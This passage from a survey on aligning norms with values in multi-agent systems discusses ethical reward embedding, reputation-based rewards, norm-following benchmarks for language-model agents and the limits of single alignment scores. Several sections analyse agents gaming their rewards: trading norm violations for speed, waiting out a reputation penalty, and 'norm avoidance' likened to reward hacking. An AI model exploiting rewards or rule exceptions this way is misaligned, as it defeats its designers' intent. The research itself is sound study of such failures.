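Here aₜ is how far step t promotes the value, from −1 to 1, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Apart from the factor 1 − γ, this is the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises. An existing learning algorithm can therefore find the best-aligned behaviour if the world behaves like a Markov decision process.

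Discounting also makes the result depend on the route again. Without discounting, sharing at the first of twenty steps and sharing at the last gave the same degree of alignment in the society with ten coins. With γ = 0.7, sharing at the first step gives 0.225 and sharing at the last gives 0.0003.

Discounting can also understate how well a protocol serves a value when the relevant actions come late. In the paper's example, a firefighter faces a moderate fire with four people inside. One protocol is to assess the situation, put the fire out in three steps and then evacuate everyone. It scores 0.83 for professionalism but only 0.12 for proximity, which here means concern for the community. The proximity score is low because the rescue starts at the fifth step, when an action counts for only a quarter of its full amount. A plain average over the eight steps would give 0.51.

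A program found 50 protocols that no other protocol dominates. The protocol with the highest proximity score (0.74) starts evacuating at once and scores 0.48 for professionalism. The fire department would then choose from the 50.

### The smallest sufficient weight

Some norms should not be open to trade-offs. A robot that shops for its owner should never steal, however much time that saves. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) presents ethical embedding, a method for finding reward weights that guarantee this. The agent has an individual reward for its own task, a normative reward that is negative when it breaks a norm, and an evaluative reward that is positive when it does something praiseworthy. A policy is *ethical* if it has the best possible totals for both the normative and the evaluative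 reward. The designer wants the agent to learn the ethical policy that is best for its own task.

Their test is a version of the civility game for a learning agent. The agent gets −1 for each move and 20 for reaching its destination, −10 for throwing the garbage at another agent, and 10 for putting it in the bin. Three policies matter, and the last three columns show their combined totals when norms and praise both have the weight w:

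| The agent | Own task | Norms | Praise | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | **2.67** | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Moves it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | **2.27** | 2.27 |
| Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.07 | 1.79 | **2.29** |

The totals match a discount factor of 0.7 and arrival on the fourth, fifth and sixth moves respectively. Reaching the bin on the fifth move earns 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4.

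The best policy changes at weights where two totals are equal. Solving 4.67 − 10w = 2.27 gives w = 0.24, and solving 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w gives w = 0.7, so the bin is the only best choice for any weight above 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71, and an agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to take the garbage to the bin.

These three policies form the part of the *convex hull* that the method needs. The convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights, so it can leave out reasonable compromises. Suppose a fourth policy put half the garbage in the bin and scored 1.3 for the task and 1.2 for praise. None of the other three dominates it, but moving the garbage aside beats it below w = 0.7, and putting the garbage in the bin does from 0.7 upwards. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode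 Distributions* (2026) points out that, in general, trying different weights finds only policies on the hull.

Ethical embedding avoids this problem because the policy it is meant to find is always on the hull. Every unethical policy has a lower total for norms and praise than the ethical ones, so a high enough weight on that total makes it worse overall. There are finitely many policies to rule out, so the highest weight that any of them requires is enough for all of them. The program computes the relevant part of the hull, picks the policy with the highest ethical total and calculates the weight at which it scores higher than the rest. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) applies the same theorem with a single reward for obeying norms.

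The theorem requires that at least one ethical policy exist, and there may be none when values conflict. If saving Hal's life earns praise and taking Carla's insulin brings a penalty, no policy can both earn the praise and avoid the penalty, so the theorem does not apply.

The definition of "ethical" is also demanding. An agent that moves the garbage without hitting anyone breaks no norm, but its policy counts as unethical because the agent could have earned praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues distinguish praiseworthy acts from duties, but their guarantee requires the agent to perform every praiseworthy act.

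### Can the agent buy a violation?

In the column for w = 0.2, the agent arrives a move earlier by hitting someone with garbage, because the time saved is worth more than the penalty. This illustrates a common objection to weights. Peter Vamplew and colleagues warned in 2018 that with fixed weights, behaviour depends heavily on the scale of the agent's own rewards.

The minimum weight answers the objection only for the rewards that the designer used to calculate it. If the reward for reaching the destination were 200 instead of 20, the policies would score 66.4, 45.5 and 30.8 for the task. The minimum weight would then be about 6.1, and an agent trained at 0.71 would go back to throwing garbage at the other agent. The minimum also depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5 it rises to 1.1, so an agent trained at 0.71 would not use the bin.

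Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, advise against choosing an enormous weight to be safe, because it can prevent agents from learning their own tasks, as it did in their experiments, and because paying out rewards may cost money. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) likewise describes the method's aim as interfering with the agent's learning as little as possible.

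But the smallest weight also leaves the smallest margin. At a weight of 0.71, taking the garbage to the bin beats leaving it by only 0.02, about 1 per cent of the total, so an agent that estimates its rewards slightly wrongly could easily settle for leaving it. Throwing the garbage at someone is worse by nearly 5, so such errors are much less likely to make the agent break the norm than skip the praiseworthy act. At a weight of 1, the margin for the bin grows to 0.72. When agents learn imperfectly, a weight comfortably above the minimum is probably better.

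### Several learners in a large world

The original guarantee applies to a single agent that finds the best policy exactly, in a world small enough for a program to compute the hull. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends it to several agents. Each agent's best policy then depends on what the others do, so the guarantee concerns equilibria.

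Mayoral-Macau and colleagues define an *ethical equilibrium* that resembles Montes and Sierra's alignment equilibrium, with ethical rewards in place of degrees of alignment. A *best-ethical equilibrium* is an ethical equilibrium in which no agent can do better at its own task by changing only its own behavior, unless the change breaks the ethical equilibrium. The weighted environment must have at least one best-ethical equilibrium.

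This condition is weaker than the one for a single agent, since the environment may have other equilibria. Suppose two agents can move a piece of garbage only by working together, and earn praise only if they succeed. If neither tries, neither gains by trying alone, so doing nothing is an equilibrium whatever weight the praise is given. It even meets the definition of a best-ethical equilibrium. Praising each agent for its attempt would fix this example, but the designer has to notice the problem first.

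Computing exact equilibria is impractical in large worlds, so Mayoral-Macau and colleagues approximate the method:

1. The agents learn with neural networks and an algorithm that gives ethical rewards absolute priority and uses individual rewards only to choose among equally ethical policies. The result is the reference policy.
2. A binary search looks for the lowest weight at which the reference policy is the best one to learn.
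3. The designer adds up the two rewards using that weight.

The designer uses a weight because other people may train agents in the environment with their own learning algorithms. If everyone used the first algorithm, the designer could keep absolute priority and skip the weight.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested this approach on a game in which agents gather food and should help one another survive. The game has more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for the exact method. The agents learned to keep the whole population alive. This is good evidence that the approach scales, but it no longer comes with a proof, because they assume that a large enough weight exists and, as they acknowledge, deep reinforcement learning approximates equilibria without theoretical guarantees.

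### Rewards that depend on reputation

Ethical embedding needs someone to write down every norm. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine written norms with unwritten ones that a program learns from examples of behaviour. The written norms cover law and safety, and the system regiments them: if the agent picks a forbidden action, the system carries out the closest permitted one. The agent can break the unwritten norms, but this damages its reputation, a number w between 0 and 1. After a serious violation w falls to 0, and each compliant step then raises it by

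α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001

A lower α therefore means slower forgiveness. The agent receives only the fraction w of any positive reward, and its negative rewards are multiplied by 2 − w. With no reputation, it gets nothing for reaching its goal, and its penalty for each step doubles.

In a small grid world, the goal is worth 100, each move costs 1, and an unwritten norm tells the agent to keep off the lawn. Varys and colleagues compare three routes:

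| α | Steps to regain full reputation | Short cut over the lawn | Longer route over the lawn | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

They conclude that the route around the lawn is always optimal once α is 1.2 or lower. But by their own formulas, an agent at α = 1 can do better by taking the short cut and then pacing back and forth for six moves until its reputation recovers, which earns about 70. At α = 0.8 this earns about 65 and no longer beats going around. The designer therefore has to find an α low enough that an agent gains nothing by violating the norm and then waiting for its reputation to recover.

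The main experiment uses a traffic simulator. A car must cross a junction where another vehicle has priority, and its reward encourages speed. The written norms are the speed limit and the rules of the junction. The unwritten norms, which a neural network learned from simulated drivers, concern how sharply drivers speed up and slow down.

| Driver | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
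| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | Stop for the other vehicle |
| Written norms only | About 150 | Legal, but accelerates abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | About 160 | Accelerates like a human, then crosses without stopping |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | 225 | Waits about as long as the human drivers |

With α at 0.5 or 10, HAVA crossed in about 200 steps, which is too fast. With α at 0.1, a statistical test found no significant difference between its driving and the human data (p = 0.42), but found clear differences for the other two agents. However, Varys and colleagues chose α by trying values until the car drove like the simulated humans, who follow the same traffic model that enforces the written norms. Real drivers would be a harder test. HAVA also copies any legal behaviour in the data, including rude driving.

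### A puppet and its conscience

HAVA represents unwritten norms in a neural network, so nobody can check why it classifies an action as unacceptable. Alcaraz's thesis keeps the reasons visible with an architecture called π-NoCCHIO, in which Pinocchio is a learning agent that will do anything for a reward and Jiminy Cricket is a separate component that judges its behaviour. The judge consists of advisors that represent stakeholders such as the user, the police or the manufacturer. Each norm comes with arguments for why it might not apply in a given situation, and counterarguments that restore it. The system works out which arguments survive, much as in Bench-Capon's frameworks, and signals to the agent whether it has committed a violation. The agent learns from this signal as it learns from its other rewards.

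Writing down every exception by hand would take too long, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data. The architecture's test environments simulate taxi journeys, with norms such as a ban on speeding.

Exceptions create a new problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Suppose a taxi may speed only when it carries a sick passenger. A taxi trained to finish its journeys sooner could learn to look for sick passengers so that the ban never applies. Giving norms more weight would not help, because the taxi breaks no norm and gets no penalty. Alcaraz compares this to reward hacking, where an agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A remedy must not punish a taxi that already has a sick passenger, so the thesis tests its countermeasures both when the agent itself triggers the exception and when something else does.

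## Norm-following in agents built on language models

Like most earlier normative agents, the taxi that Alcaraz trained can follow only norms written in a formal language. Some of the earlier agents that the thesis reviews predict whether an action would break a norm and weigh the gain against the likely sanction. These agents apply a norm whenever its conditions hold, but a programmer usually has to encode each norm, and the agents can't recognise a situation that the program doesn't describe.

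Designers can give an agent built on a language model its norms in ordinary language, without translating a rule such as "knock before entering" into logic. The model may also have learned norms from its training data that nobody would think to write down, such as not handing a guest a dirty mug. But the designer loses the guarantee that the agent will follow a norm, because even if the model follows a norm in its prompt nearly every time, nothing in how it generates text ensures that it will.

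To follow norms, a language model has to identify the norm that applies, detect violations, decide whether to comply, and learn norms that a group enforces without stating them. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

### Identifying the norm that applies

In Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, the test is a request to a robot. Someone serving drinks asks for "the mug", and there is one clean mug and two dirty ones. The words fit all three, so the robot has to know that people serve drinks in clean mugs. If the task were cleaning up, the same words would mean a dirty one. The full test has 9,000 scenes built around seven norms and two conflicts between norms, for instance that clearing up hazards comes before dirty dishes. These are the percentages of correct choices for four of the twelve models and for all of them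 together:

| Model | Scene in words | Scene in words and logic | Words, logic and a list of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 60 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 51 | 94 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 45 | 45 | 80 |
| Llama-3 3B | 34 | 12 | 27 |
| Average of all twelve | 45 | 44 | 71 |

Describing the scene in logic did not help on average. Listing the norms helped a great deal, but Llama-3 3B did worse with the list than with the plain description, so stating a norm does not guarantee a correct action.

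The low scores without the list are harder to interpret. The researchers counted an object as correct if their norm picked it out and no other object got more votes from human participants. In the 51 test scenes, only about half of the participants' answers named that object alone, and another third named it together with others. A model that scores 57 per cent may therefore identify what the speaker meant about as well as people do. The list also contains the rules the researchers used to build the answers, so the last column mostly measures whether a model can apply rules it has been given.

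### Detecting a violation

A norm is much easier to name when a story is about it. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models 30 short stories about knocking, littering, queuing, punctuality and giving up a seat to the elderly. In some versions, a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In others, a character breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the hardest version, a bystander also punishes the people who let the violation pass, so the story involves a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. The models named the norm and the person it applied to, and answered six yes-or-no questions.

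The models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly for written stories and 84 per cent for comic strips of the same stories. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 and 92.5 per cent. For comparison, always answering "no" would score 69 per cent, because "no" is the right answer to 25 of the 36 yes-or-no questions about each norm. The models did worse on metanorms, which agents need to reason about in order to police one another. Their median score on metanorms was 75 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for ordinary violations.

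Detection also requires evidence, and language models often write rules that don't account for what evidence will exist. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, give the example of a restaurant's attendance policy that relies on staff testimony when the only records are check-in logs. Their program first searches for a combination of five parts: who the rule covers, what triggers it, what it requires, what counts as evidence and how to enforce it. A language model then turns the result into prose. On 88 test goals, the average quality rating was 81.0 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for direct prompting.

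An automatic check also tested whether the available records could support each rule. It passed 51 per cent of the rules from the search and none of the directly prompted rules. This result probably exaggerates the difference, because the check examines the five-part structure, which a directly prompted model does not produce. On 53 tasks that were adapted from real policies and spelled out the parts, 62 per cent of the directly prompted rules passed, compared with all of the rules from the search.

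### Deciding whether to comply

An agent that recognises a norm may still have good reason to break it, as when a driver crosses to the wrong side of an empty road to pass a parked vehicle. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed et al., 2026) adds an explicit test of such reasons to agents in a simulated town. The language model rates from 1 to 100 how legitimate a violation would be, based on whether complying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible and whether a lawful alternative exists. If the rating is below the agent's threshold, the prompt instructs the agent to comply, however convenient the violation would be. The model sets each agent's threshold from a description of its personality, so cautious agents need stronger reasons to break a norm.

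The table shows how often agents running on GPT-4o did each thing. The ordinary agents have memory and plans but no special component for rules:

| | Ordinary agent | PAVE without the threshold | PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks traffic rules to escape a fire | 0.12 | not given | 0.81 |
| Breaks unrelated rules while escaping | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Obeys an officer who holds it back | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
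| Jaywalks when late and others do it | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The ordinary agents mostly stayed where they were because their software rated the fire about as important as a red light. The software was set up to give high ratings to socially unusual events, such as a break-up.

Yehia and colleagues call the threshold a hard gate, but the language model applies it by following an instruction. Agents running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini still jaywalked 10 per cent of the time and obeyed the officer only 71 per cent of the time. One line of ordinary code could compare the rating with the threshold instead, which would make the gate hard, although the rating would still come from the model. Yehia and colleagues also made a contestable choice that affects the third row. They count it as a success when agents obey an officer who holds people back during a fire, even when the agents themselves rate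 leaving as legitimate.

### Learning a norm that nobody states

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a small model, Gemma-3 4B, into a group with two other language-model agents that discuss difficult exam questions. The newcomer has to work out the group's hidden norm for itself. It does better if it can read the others' reasoning, but they share it only if its messages obey the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The study uses 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so that a model can't know them from its training.

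A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates almost never picked up the norm, even when it ran on a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. It did much better with a separate normative module that edits each of its messages to fit the norm before the others see it. One module imitates the others' messages directly, another writes down its best guess at the norm before editing, and a third compares accepted messages with rejected ones. Success still varied widely with the type of norm and the model that ran the module.

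The researchers then gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced, such as writing entirely in lower case. The modules that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. That could be sensible, because a newcomer who can't tell which behaviours matter loses little by copying them all. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment in which copying had a downside. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents habits such as opening with a sonnet. The modules kept copying, and the newcomers ran out of room for the answer and the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for running the modules, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a downside.

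In these debates the newcomer sees only its own exclusion. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes sanctions public. A newcomer moves around a simulated café or shop with up to nine other agents, and a red X appears on anyone who breaks the hidden norm. The 50 norms include forbidden zones, required exits and oddly shaped queues. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and has to rely on that description in new situations.

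The seven language models tested included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of the tests. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned but learned little from seeing others sanctioned, and extra training barely changed this. A care robot with this weakness would have to break a household's rules before it learned them.

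### Joining language models with explicit norms

One response to these failures is to keep the norms in a formal language and use the language model for everything else. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for teams of programmers and AI agents. Each agent has beliefs, goals, plans and a memory, and can ask a language model to write code or judge whether a task is feasible. A norm is a structured record of who owes what to whom, under what condition. For example, once the coding agent has finished a task, the testing agent must check it for privacy leaks.

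A component called the normative reasoner checks for violations at three points:

- Goals: it rejects or revises a goal that would mean storing private user data.
- Plans: it discards a plan that would write secret access keys into the code.
- Actions: if a logging tool records users' internet addresses by accident, it has them removed.

People talk to the agents in ordinary language. For example, when a team lead promises to review some code within 24 hours, the language model turns the promise into a formal commitment. If the model misinterprets the sentence, the reasoner will enforce the wrong commitment.

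Hand-written logic can also fail to match what its author meant. The paper explains that a task counts as incomplete if the agent has just adopted it or is revising it, but the printed rule requires both at once. Under that rule, a newly adopted task does not count as incomplete, so the agent would never start on it. Dam and colleagues have built the core of a single agent but have not yet implemented norms between agents or tested the system with developers.

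In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) propose starting with a description of the agent's role, including its traits, values and responsibilities, and adding norms as a separate structure. They argue that rules make obligations clear but give an agent little guidance in open-ended situations. The proposal is conceptual and not supported by an experiment.

### A community with adjustable values

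These studies test whether agents follow norms, but none measures how far a norm promotes a value. Research on language-model agents mostly describes value alignment in words. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, treats value alignment as the problem of how agents develop shared norms and ways of coordinating.

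The closest counterpart to the degree of alignment is CIVA, a simulated community that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built in *Human Values Matter* (2026) to study what happens when its members' values change. It starts with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, who work in three factories and need about one unit of resources a day to survive. Each day they can also look for better work, add to the population, give resources away, attack one another or merge factories, and they send each other messages. Prompts emphasise or remove one of Schwartz's ten values in some or all residents. The main score is the average population over the run divided by the starting population.

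Removing benevolence or security from everyone quickly led to collapse. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, and changing conformity made almost no difference. Removing tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled down. Some effects were sudden. For example, the score dropped sharply once about a quarter of the residents lacked benevolence, and emphasising power had an abrupt effect once it applied to about three quarters of them.

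Zhang and colleagues also estimated the gap between a community's stable population and the lower population from which it can't recover. The gap was 19.0 in the unmodified community, 5.4 without benevolence and 11.2 without power. Emphasising power is therefore harmful, but removing it also makes the community more fragile.

The community lives close to starvation by design. Its factories can produce at most 25 units a day, about what 25 residents consume, and they approach that limit only with many workers. A factory with n workers reaches this share of its capacity:

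1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

If the factories were the same size and the residents were spread evenly, each factory would run at about 67 per cent, and the community would produce 17 units a day. Cooperation is bound to matter under these conditions. Zhang and colleagues accept that the results may not apply to richer or better regulated communities.

### What it would take to score a norm

CIVA changes what the agents value and measures how the community fares. Measuring a degree of alignment requires changing the rules instead and judging the result against a value. CIVA already has some of what this needs, such as an indicator equal to 1 minus the Gini index of the residents' holdings, averaged over time. Emphasising tradition raised this indicator from 0.5 to 0.7, which on Montes and Sierra's scale is a rise from 0 to 0.4 for equality. However, the calculation leaves out residents who starve,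 so a community can score as more equal because its poorest members have died. A semantics function for equality would have to count these residents.

Nobody can list all the paths such a community might take, but, as in the tax model, one could average the scores of the final states over many simulated runs. Each run requires many calls to the language model, though. If perceiving, sending messages, acting and updating the memory each take one call, 25 residents make 100 calls a day, or 10,000 in a run of 100 days. The 500 runs that Montes and Sierra used for each tax code would then take five million calls. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs for each setting of their indicators. If half of all runs end in collapse, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 0.29 with three runs and 0.02 with 500.

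The degree of alignment would also depend on the language model, which determines how likely each transition is. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with a Mistral model, the general patterns held but the thresholds for collapse changed. A degree calculated with one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, so the designer would have to run the simulation again after every update. The ranking of two norms might change less often than their degrees, but this would need testing across several models.

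The designer also has to decide how to put a norm into force. The simulator can regiment a ban on attacks by disabling them, and the ban's score then depends on how the residents adapt. If the ban is only a sentence in the prompt, its score also depends on the model's tendency to follow it. Recording how often the residents comply would help to separate this tendency from the merits of the norm.

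Even a high rate of compliance does not show that the norm caused it. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that agents may cooperate because they share expectations, because cooperating benefits them or because they imitate one another. They had 12 agents play 20 rounds of a game in which each agent divides ten tokens between itself and a common pool. After every round, they asked the agents privately what others typically contribute and what people ought to contribute.

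The agents came to agree more closely about what others do than about what they ought to do. The questions were meant to explain the agents' behaviour, but they also changed it, because each agent saw its earlier answers when it made its next decision. Average contributions rose by 0.58 tokens with GPT-4o-mini and by 1.39 with Mistral-7B. A designer who wants to know why a norm works would therefore need some runs without the questions.

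## What a single number for alignment assumes

Suppose one norm system scores 0.95 for equality and another scores 0.60. A designer who cares about equality will adopt the first, and this choice is sound only if seven things are true:

1. Observable features of a state show how well it satisfies a value.
2. It makes sense to average the scores of different states.
3. Where several values matter, one scale can measure gains and losses in all of them.
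4. Only outcomes count.
5. The designer knows how the agents are likely to behave.
6. The designer may decide what a value means.
7. Values and norms stay the same while the designer measures.

Researchers disagree about several of these assumptions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) sorts papers by whether they treat values as measurable, whether they treat them as static or changing, and whose values they refer to.

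### Features that stand in for a value

In the tax model, the fairness score depends on the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. This measures fairness only loosely, because it counts an evader who started out poor and was never caught as a success, and one who started out rich and dropped to the second-poorest fifth after heavy fines as a failure. The formula also works only if there are few evaders. With 50 evaders, only 40 fit into the poorest fifth, so even a society that punished every one could not score above 0.6. Montes and Sierra note that the formula would need changing in that case.

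The best reply is that a stand-in only has to rank the available norm systems correctly, not match the value perfectly, and the designer can revise it. Montes and Sierra expect designers to examine the results, adjust the formulas and search again. In their own example, the fairness norms harmed honest agents, and this harm shows up in the plots of final wealth but not in the scores, so designers have to examine more than the scores.

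### Scores that support an average

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished kinds of scale by what their numbers mean. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the principle behind the distinction, which is that if several ways of assigning the numbers are equally legitimate, one should use only statistics that do not depend on the choice. By this principle, a mean requires at least an interval scale.

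The scale of a semantics function, from −1 to 1, does not settle whether the step from 0.2 to 0.4 is as large as the step from 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose a steady norm always leads to a Gini index G of 0.25, and a risky norm leads to 0.04 or 0.49 with equal probability:

| Formula for equality | Steady norm | Risky norm | Better norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2G | 0.50 | (0.92 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.47 | Steady |
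| 1 − 2√G | 0 | (0.60 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.10 | Risky |

Both formulas run from 1 for perfect equality to −1 for perfect inequality and rank every pair of states the same way, but they give different results for which norm is better aligned.

The median would avoid the problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But a norm that ruins the society in four runs out of ten can have the same median as one that never does. Stevens also tolerated averaging ordinal scores in practice, because psychologists often get useful results from it and the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his whole classification of scales.

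A better reply is that designers can find out how large the steps are by asking people to choose between a certain result and a gamble. If people are indifferent between a sure Gini index of 0.25 and an even chance of 0.04 or 0.49, the sure result should score halfway between the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that scores suited to averaging exist whenever a person's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways. But such scores have no natural zero, so they can be averaged but not multiplied. Montes and Sierra's combined score for equality and fairness is a product, and it ranks the equality norms below having no taxes. If both values ran from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, the products would be about 0.35 for the equality norms and 0.14 for no taxes, which would reverse the ranking.

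### One scale for several values

One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions is that a person can compare any two options. Conflicts between values make this doubtful. Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that judging values by their outcomes "eventually commits to commensurable values", though not to any particular way of combining them. Montes and Sierra give all values the same range to make them easier to compare, but equal scores on two values need not be equally good. A score of 1 means perfect equality for one value, while for the other it means that every evader is in the poorest fifth.

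Some philosophers think no common scale exists. Suppose a town council has to choose between putting cameras in the main square, for security, and leaving them out, for privacy, and finds neither option better. If the two were equal, any small improvement to one, such as cameras that prevent one more theft a year, would make it the better option. If the council still finds neither option better after such an improvement, the two were not equal. Options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. Two numbers cannot be incommensurable, because either one is larger or they are equal.

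The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several replies. Perhaps one option is better and the council lacks the knowledge to see it. Perhaps "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and this is a borderline case. Both replies allow for a number, though an unknown or imprecise one. Ruth Chang's reply does not, because she argues that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". On her view, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, since both were far more creative than a mediocre sculptor, but neither was more creative than the other and they were not exactly equal.

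*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) suggests that a program could recognise hard choices by using several scoring formulas, each with slightly different but acceptable weights, and preferring an option only if all the formulas agreed. In the civility game, if the acceptable weights for civility run from 2 to 4, every formula selects the duty to clean the garbage in one's way, so the choice is clear. If weights up to 6 are acceptable, the formulas disagree and the program should report a hard choice.

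A list of undominated norm systems, like the one NOVA produces, does not rank the systems on it, even when the choice between them is easy. A norm that saves a thousand lives and delays one traveller by a minute does not dominate having no norm, so the two could both be on the list. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that somebody still has to pick one option, and argues that this means using hidden weights, breaking ties arbitrarily or asking people every time, which is impractical at scale. Asking people is probably impractical for an agent that acts every second, but it is feasible for a government that adopts a tax code perhaps once a year. In a liver transplant study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, plotted the trade-offs between deaths, regional equity and transport distance, and left the choice to policymakers.

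One advantage of a single number is that it can keep a council from ending up with a worse version of a rule it already had. Without a score, the council could replace its privacy rule with a camera scheme, then replace that with a slightly worse privacy rule, and defend each step because neither option was better. This cannot happen if the council only moves to a higher score.

### Rights and procedures

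In Schwartz's theory, which Montes and Sierra build on, values apply to ways of behaving as well as to end states. Their formula scores only end states. Suppose two tax offices fine the same people the same amounts, but only one grants a hearing first. Wealth ends up distributed the same way, so both get the same scores for equality and fairness.

The designer can add the missing information by recording in each state how many people paid a fine without a hearing, so that the score goes down with each case. This treats violations of a right as one more quantity to minimise, which the philosopher Robert Nozick criticised in 1974 as a "utilitarianism of rights". If denying one person a hearing prevented five other denials, the office would score better by denying it. People who believe in rights usually think the office still may not deny it.

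A more promising reply is to treat the right to a hearing as a constraint rather than as part of the score. Montes and Sierra's method already lets the designer limit the parameters before the search begins. They cap the chance of catching an evader at 50 per cent, for example. A designer could likewise allow only norm systems that guarantee a hearing and use the degree of alignment to choose among those, so the number would not have to express everything that matters about a norm.

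### How agents will behave

Sierra and colleagues' assumption that all transitions are equally likely can hide a real difference between norms. Let the society with ten coins start in Even or Uneven with equal probability and make one move. One norm makes grabbing impossible, and the other forces the richer agent to share. With a score of 1 for Even and 0.4 for Uneven, the average scores are:

| Chance that the richer agent shares freely | Chance that an agent grabs | Ban on grabbing | Duty to share |
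|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The two norms tie when the probabilities are equal. The duty to share is clearly better if agents mostly leave things as they are, and the ban is clearly better if they tend to change things.

Designers can estimate these probabilities from data or try several models of behaviour. But a norm may change the behaviour the estimate is based on. If a norm makes sharing compulsory only in some cases, for example, people who used to share freely might stop sharing in the others. A norm that scores best under several plausible models is therefore a safer choice than one that scores best by a wide margin under a single model.

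### The designer's authority

Montes and Sierra give the designer "complete control" over what a value means, for the practical reason that a concrete goal can be checked and an abstract value cannot. But a taxpayer might think fairness means that people pay what they can afford. Under rules tuned to keep evaders poor, this taxpayer could be one of the honest agents who remain among the poorest. A fairness score of 0.93 would then be absurd to the taxpayer, even though it is correct by the designer's formula.

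The formalism doesn't limit how a designer defines a value. One of Sierra and colleagues' four definitions of equality rewards an agent's own gain regardless of equality. A designer who wanted to justify having no taxes could choose such a formula and publish the resulting score.

One defence of the method is that somebody has to decide what the value means, and a published formula is easier to challenge than an official's private judgement. The designer also need not decide. Communities can agree on the properties that matter to them, and researchers can try to learn a formula from people's judgements. Montes and Sierra hope for a system that turns abstract values into formulas automatically. That would save work, but it would move the decision from a designer to a program, and the taxpayer would have even less say.

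### Values that move

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, reject the idea that values and norms hold still. They study systems in which people act through software agents under shared norms. Such a system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms and its members' values are aligned, so that members can follow both. This may not last, because members come and go, circumstances change, and values and norms influence each other. They list six kinds of misalignment:

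| Conflict between | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious objections |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone wears no mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is compulsory for someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who wear no masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule outlasts the pandemic |
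| A norm and what people do | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

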